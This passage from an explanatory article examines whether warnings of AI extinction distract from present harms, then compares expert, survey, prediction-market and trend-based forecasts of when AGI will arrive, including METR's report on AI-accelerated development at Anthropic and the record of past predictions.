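Only the +0.18 is statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, and it goes against the charge. The correction is needed because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three of 69 tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if none of the effects were real. The fall of 0.42 in perceived impact narrowly misses significance after the correction (p = 0.051), so it deserves some attention. But it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment, in which each person rated every outcome instead of one from each category.

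Reading headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In every group, though, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms and more likely to cause them.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that reading about extinction makes people forget about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, since participants saw five headlines and answered straight away. Participants could also rate both dangers highly, whereas foundations and parliamentary committees have to choose how to divide limited money and hearing time. Hoes and Gilardi asked people to rank outcomes in the first two experiments, which is closer to such a choice, but they based their test of the charge on the ratings.

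Some readers have overstated the result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a forum post, concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Emma Hoes herself is more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding or regulators' attention.

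### Budgets, summits and experts

There is less evidence about institutions, and it is mixed. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI came out in October 2023, after months of public argument about extinction, and still covered bias, privacy, fraud and jobs. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's organisation $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. But the order might have done more about bias, and the grant might have been larger, without the argument about extinction.

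At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, only one of the four discussions of risk was mainly about democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers had said that existing international and national processes were the best place to deal with present harms. Dividing the work this way is reasonable if those processes get enough money and time, but otherwise it distracts from present harms.

Experts also don't divide neatly into those who worry about present harms and those who worry about AGI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three of 24 kinds of risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. If they had chosen at random, about 12.5% of them would have picked each risk. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Either concern could have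 led someone to choose any of these three.

Campaigners worried about advanced AI may even have a practical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public and that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for campaigning and policy organisations, so they have an interest in which messages succeed, but their finding fits the higher ratings that people gave present harms in the experiments.

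A better test of the charge would track the budgets and hearing time of particular regulators over several years, before and after they took up AGI. This would show whether their attention had shifted, but whether the shift was justified would still depend on how likely and how near AGI is. People who disagree about this will also disagree about what counts as a distraction.

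## How near experts think AGI is

As of late 2026, published forecasts of when AGI will arrive range from 2027 to the next century, and Huang and Brockman say it already has. Forecasters often answer different questions, so a date means little unless the reader knows exactly what event it refers to and how the forecaster arrived at it.

Many of the forecasts that people quote come from four sources. The research organisation AI Impacts surveys people who publish AI research. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results. The Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing panel of experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts about world events). The panel's latest dates for AGI are in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Metaculus is a website where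 anyone can enter a forecast. The AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, builds models that extend current trends. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the project's most recent dates.

The median in the table is the year by which the forecast gives the event a 50% chance.

| Source | Date of forecast | Event | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
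| **AI Impacts** | October 2023 | High-level machine intelligence (HLMI): unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 | 10% chance by 2027 |
| **AI Impacts** | October 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 | 10% chance by 2037 |
| **AI Impacts** | December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 | – |
| **Forecasting Research Institute, experts** | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that affordable AI outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065, on the same condition |
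| **Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters** | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, on the same condition | – |
| **Metaculus, "weakly general"** | July 2026 | One system passes four tests, including school mathematics and a video game | August 2028 | – |
| **Metaculus, "first general"** | July 2026 | One system passes four harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 | 25% by 2029, in early 2026 |
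| **AI Futures** | November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | 2027 | February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method |
| **AI Futures** | November 2026 | AI outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks | – | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

### Surveys of AI researchers

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. About 15% of them, or 2,778 people, replied. The other 85% might have answered differently, and people with strong views about AGI may have been more likely to take part. The respondents know how AI systems work, but AI Impacts didn't choose them for their skill at forecasting.

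Each respondent's answers paired three years with three probabilities. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. It can hide a lot of disagreement, because it looks much the same whether everyone is unsure or half the respondents expect HLMI soon and half expect it late.

AI Impacts put the question about occupations to a different, randomly chosen part of the sample. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should also be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 69 years later. Grace and colleagues don't know why. One possible reason is that respondents to the occupations question first considered particular jobs, including one they expected to be among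 the last that machines could take over, and thinking about the hardest case may have led them to give a later date.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, offer another explanation, that automating every occupation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But both questions told respondents to think about what is feasible, not what employers would adopt. (Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, though people checked and revised it.)

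AI Impacts gets different forecasts for the same event depending on how it words the question. It asks some respondents for the years by which the chance of the event will reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and others for the chance that it will happen by fixed years. The fixed-years question tends to produce later dates. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing effects shift forecasts by 10 to 15 years.

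The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2060 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used nearly the same questions as the 2022 survey, so wording can't explain the change between those two. AI Impacts published the 2042 figure in September 2026, but the respondents answered before any of the 2025 and 2026 models were released, so a survey today might give a different date.

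### A panel with a stricter definition of AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. Its definition of AGI requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces. This definition is much stricter than OpenAI's charter, which requires only "most" work, and is closer to Google DeepMind's Level 3 than to Level 2.

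The experts' median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40% (0.8 × 50%). It reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%). That is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, so the overall median is around 2057. This estimate is rough because the median answers to separate questions may come from different people, but it is a better figure than 2050 to compare with AI Impacts' 2042.

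HLMI is harder to achieve than the panel's AGI because it includes physical tasks and must be cheaper than people, yet AI Impacts' respondents expect it about 15 years sooner. The difference in definitions should have had the opposite effect, so the gap must come from who answered, when they answered or how each group asked the question.

The panel's unusual question may push its dates later, because panelists forecast when more than half of the panel will *agree* that AGI exists. If AGI arrived in 2040 and most members took five years to accept it, the correct answer would be 2045. Given the arguments over GPT-6 Astra, such a delay is quite possible.

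A similar feature led the Forecasting Research Institute to misreport a result from an earlier round. The Institute had said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of very rapid progress by 2030. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) pointed out that this treated the answers as ordinary probabilities, when the question had asked for something else. The Institute's correction, recorded in *Introducing LEAP*, is that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to *say* in 2030 that the rapid scenario matched reality best. An expert could be certain that the scenario was wrong and still expect 23% of the panel to choose it.

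The panel's other answers help explain why its AGI dates are so late. The median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expects this by 2028. Both groups put AGI about 20 years after that. They expect fast progress on benchmarks, but a long gap between completing a day's programming and outperforming the best professionals in every office job.

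### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus has separate questions about when a "weakly general" AI and the "first general" AI will arrive. Each requires a single system to pass four tests.

| | "Weakly general" AI | "First general" AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversation** | Pass a Turing test at the standard of the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, against judges trying to expose it |
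| **Knowledge or reasoning** | Score 90% on sentences in which a pronoun is ambiguous without common sense | Average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject |
| **Technical skill** | Match the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admissions test | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first try |
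| **Learning or physical skill** | Learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions |

The model car test requires physical work, which most definitions of AGI leave out, including those from Google DeepMind, Hendrycks and the Forecasting Research Institute. A system that could replace every lawyer and programmer would therefore still not count as "first general" AI if robots' hands were too clumsy for the test. In other respects the question is easier to satisfy than the Institute's, because a system could pass all four tests without being able to do every office job.

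Forecasters put "first general" AI about 50 years away in 2020. By 2025 they put it only about five years away, according to Sarma and colleagues. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports a median of 2033 in early 2026, which is later than the 2025 forecast. By July the median was October 2032. The TechBullion article is not very careful, since it gives the date from AI Impacts' 2023 survey as 2040 instead of 2047. The median for "weakly general" AI fell from roughly 2040 to the late 2020s during 2022 and has stayed there.

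The "weakly general" question may now depend more on someone organising a test than on progress in AI. Language models have long been good at school mathematics, but the Loebner Prize no longer runs, so somebody would have to arrange an equivalent test. A forecaster who thought today's models could pass every part might still choose 2028 to allow time for this.

### From trends to an automated coder

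AI Futures starts with a narrower event than AGI, the arrival of an Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They use three methods to estimate when it will arrive.

In the original method, the nonprofit METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model that succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours has a 50% time horizon of two hours. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that ordinary benchmarks soon become too easy and their scores aren't comparable, whereas human time gives one scale for models released years apart.

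A forecaster then has to decide how long a task an Automated Coder must be able to complete and how fast the time horizon will grow. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, compares the original trend, in which the horizon doubled every seven months, with a newer doubling time of 3.5 months. Suppose today's best model has a horizon of 16 hours.

| Task length an Automated Coder needs | Time if the horizon doubles every 3.5 months | Time if it doubles every 7 months |
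|---|---|---|
| **A working month** (167 hours) | 1 year | 2 years |
| **A working year** (2,000 hours) | 2 years | 4 years |
| **100 working years** (200,000 hours) | 4 years | 8 years |

The same measurement can therefore support dates seven years apart. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead say they don't know which row is right, or whether any finite task length would be enough. They add that people disagree about whether each doubling will come sooner than the last. Their full model uses the horizon to estimate how much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder needs, then forecasts when a company will have that much.

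Their favourite method uses coding uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. An uplift of one means no help, so they subtract one to get the gain, then estimate how quickly the gain doubles. Suppose engineers now work three times as fast with AI, a gain of two, and the gain doubles every six months. If an Automated Coder would make them 33 times as fast, a gain of 32, it is four doublings, or two years, away. The weakness is that companies often measure uplift by asking employees, who may overestimate it.

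The third method uses AI companies' revenue as an indirect measure of what their systems can do. If a company earned $100 billion a year and its revenue tripled annually, it would reach $1 trillion in just over two years. But forecasters still have to guess how much revenue an Automated Coder would bring in, and revenue also depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers change their habits.

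An Automated Coder might not meet any of the main definitions of AGI. It might be unable to teach a class or handle a legal dispute, and its owner might still need people to decide which research ideas to pursue. Second Thoughts made a similar point in 2025, when many readers took METR's original study as confirmation that AGI was less than five years away. The study measured software tasks, and Second Thoughts thought it showed little about AGI except that the most aggressive forecasts were probably wrong.

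AI Futures' path from an Automated Coder to AGI depends on AI speeding up AI research. Its next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely solely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The milestone after that is "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. Only this last milestone clearly resembles AGI, and it is stricter than most definitions of AGI.

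### How the AI Futures dates moved

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, when *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, considered 2027 the most likely single year for an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. His median estimate had already moved to 2028, though many readers took the title as a forecast.

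In December 2025 the AI Futures Project pushed back its forecast for full coding automation by three to five years. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes much of the change to lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%.

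News reports of these changes were often outdated or inconsistent. In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported a revision that was nine months old and that Kokotajlo had since partly reversed. According to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, the 2034 date was for superintelligence, not AGI.

The largest change came on 10 November 2026. Lifland and colleagues now all think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Lifland's previous median was about 2030. The main reason for the change was a METR report on Anthropic, published five days earlier.

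### METR's report on Anthropic

In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* (2026) found strong evidence that AI progress had accelerated on three of four measures, and linked the acceleration to models that reason before answering. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, thought it was too early to tell whether Anthropic had started a new acceleration. He noted that Anthropic's Mythos model was a single data point and that its results might have come from an unusually large increase in computing power.

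METR then spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's index of benchmark results, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the previous one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

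Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The company had a commercial reason to keep its methods secret, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

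METR also gave reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster. Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence because the staff had put little effort into answering informal polls, and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by as much. Researchers still used the models mainly as assistants.

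METR's figures imply a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times, which surprised people who had thought carefully about the subject. Even under the most aggressive version of the AI Futures model, the chance of such a speed-up was less than 4%. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, also reports that some experts who had expected such a speed-up later changed their minds.

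Still, one report about one company is a narrow basis for moving a date by three years. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors. They also use the result to argue for a pause in AI development. Their methods give different dates. Extending employees' reports of uplift gives mid-2028, while their full model, adjusted to fit a speed-up of 1.7 times, gives February 2027.

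In the post *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agrees that predicted dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving in 2027 at a little under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

### What prominent individuals have said

Surveys combine many anonymous answers, whereas news reports tend to quote a few famous people. Most of those people have money or a reputation at stake, and each means something different by AGI.

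| Person | Statement | What he meant | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dario Amodei** | October 2024: perhaps as early as 2026. January 2026: within a few years, possibly by 2027 | "Powerful AI", with Nobel-level ability in most fields and able to work towards goals by itself | Runs Anthropic |
| **Demis Hassabis** | Early 2026: about a 50% chance by 2030 | A system with all the mental abilities people have | Runs Google DeepMind |
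| **Sam Altman** | February 2025: AGI is "coming into view". October 2025: an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Human-level work on increasingly complex problems in many fields; the researcher is a narrower goal | Runs OpenAI |
| **Geoffrey Hinton** | May 2023: 5 to 20 years, without much confidence | AI more intelligent than people | Had just left Google so that he could speak freely |
| **Yann LeCun** | October 2024: several years, if not a decade | Human-level AI, which he thinks language models alone won't reach | Worked at Meta; has since founded a company that uses another approach |
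| **Gary Marcus** | End of 2024: not by the end of 2027 | Success at eight of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage | Writes books and a newsletter critical of the industry |
| **Andrej Karpathy** | October 2025: about a decade | A system that can do any economically valuable knowledge work | Ran an education start-up |

*The road to artificial general intelligence* (2025), published by MIT Technology Review Insights and sponsored by the chip designer Arm, quotes Amodei's "powerful AI" and Altman's "coming into view" together as signs of optimism. Only Amodei's statement gives a date, and the milestone it describes is more demanding than Altman's. Hassabis's figure and Amodei's January statement are from TechBullion.

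The heads of AI companies give some of the earliest dates, as one would expect if they wanted to attract investors. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, argue that the companies' definitions are also political instruments, which direct attention towards certain abilities and help justify their business models. But commercial interest doesn't always favour an early date. LeCun's company benefits if investors think language models have reached their limits, and Marcus's readers may expect scepticism. Commercial interest also can't explain AI Futures' dates, since the group doesn't sell AI systems, though an alarming forecast does bring it attention.

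### Why the dates differ

Differences in definitions and wording explain much of the range in expert forecasts. In one survey, changing "every task" to "every occupation" moved the forecast date by 69 years. But experts would still disagree if they all answered the same question. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, who work in the same organisation and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

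The two most detailed sources in the table disagree about timing as well as definitions. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave only about a 20% chance by 2039 (0.8 × 25%), even though their question had a lower bar. The experts answered six months before METR's report and had to predict when the panel would agree, but these differences seem too small to explain the whole gap.

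Experts probably disagree most about whether AI will speed up AI research. If it does, AGI that would be ten years away at the old pace of progress could arrive sooner.

| What happens to the pace | Time until AGI |
|---|---|
| **It stays the same** | 10 years |
| **It doubles now and then stays constant** | 5 years |
| **It doubles now and keeps doubling every year** | About 2 years |
| **The same, but half of the work can't go faster than before** | About 6.5 years |

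METR's report is evidence for the second row, at least at one company and for tasks that are easy to check. Very early dates for AGI require something more like the third row, in which each improvement brings the next one sooner. To get from the second row to the third, one has to assume that a trend visible for about a year will continue.

The fourth row shows how much an obstacle matters. Some experiments may take a fixed amount of time, some data may be hard to collect, and useful ideas may become harder to find. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion. Its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

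Other researchers do expect serious obstacles. In a 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI, according to Voss. This doesn't rule out AGI arriving early by another route. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert quoted by Antena 3, expects the "enormous inertia" of the real world to delay complete social change. Like Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, his is mainly about adoption, so it is a weaker reason to expect AGI itself to come late.

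Computing power might also produce two separate periods in which AGI is likely. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that much recent progress came from companies buying more chips, which they can't do at the same rate forever. AGI may arrive while spending is still growing fast, but if it doesn't, the wait could be much longer. A single median forecast from someone who believes this can be misleading, because it may fall between the two periods, when AGI is less likely.

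Experts are also unsure of their own answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel to each expert's own uncertainty, and the other half to disagreement between experts. Even if the experts agreed with each other, their forecasts would still cover a wide range of dates.

### How past forecasts turned out

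Nobody can yet judge a forecasting method on its record of predicting AGI, but people have made many forecasts about smaller advances in AI. These advances have often come sooner than superforecasters and experts expected. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters had put the chance of this at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025).

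In the Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median superforecaster predicted 3.5 hours. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Before it closed three weeks later, METR had published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Mythos, so most of the predicted rise had already happened.

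In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders had mostly predicted advances a little too early, but reading their "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have been quite accurate. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so the conclusion favors his earlier view, but he also reports that his own forecasts underestimated progress.

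The most famous bold predictions have done badly by their stated dates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five by September 2026, and only the one about the mathematics olympiad had come true. It marked four as missed:

- Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete
- Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025
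- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025

Five prominent predictions aren't a fair sample, but the misses show that a prediction can miss its deadline and still come true. In January 2026, the head of Anthropic's coding product said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). By the company's own account, then, Amodei's prediction came true there soon after the deadline. Musk, by contrast, moved his deadline to the end of 2026.

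A good record of forecasting benchmark results doesn't show who is right about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level machines after 2030 did slightly better on that year's questions than people who expected them sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Someone who expects AGI soon and someone who expects it in 30 years can make the same forecast about next year's test scores and disagree about what will follow from them.

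Frequent changes to the forecasts are another reason to doubt them. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that in 2023 and 2024 the named forecasters it tracks generally moved their dates earlier, in 2025 they moved them later, and in the first months of 2026 they moved them earlier again. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but one who already expects to choose an earlier date next year should choose it now. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters, concludes that none of them seems especially reliable. AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion, but the forecasts neither establish it nor rule it out.

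Some forecasts will be hard to grade even after their date has passed. On 8 October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich published the latest edition of his yearly *State of AI Report*, with nine predictions for the next 12 months. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the last one, "AGI 2027", has no definition. The report's grading is normally quite strict, with two of the previous year's ten predictions counted as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. But by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard, AGI already existed when Benaich made the prediction, while the Forecasting Research Institute's definition is far harder to meet. Unless Benaich adds a definition beforehand, whoever grades the prediction will have to choose one after seeing what happened.
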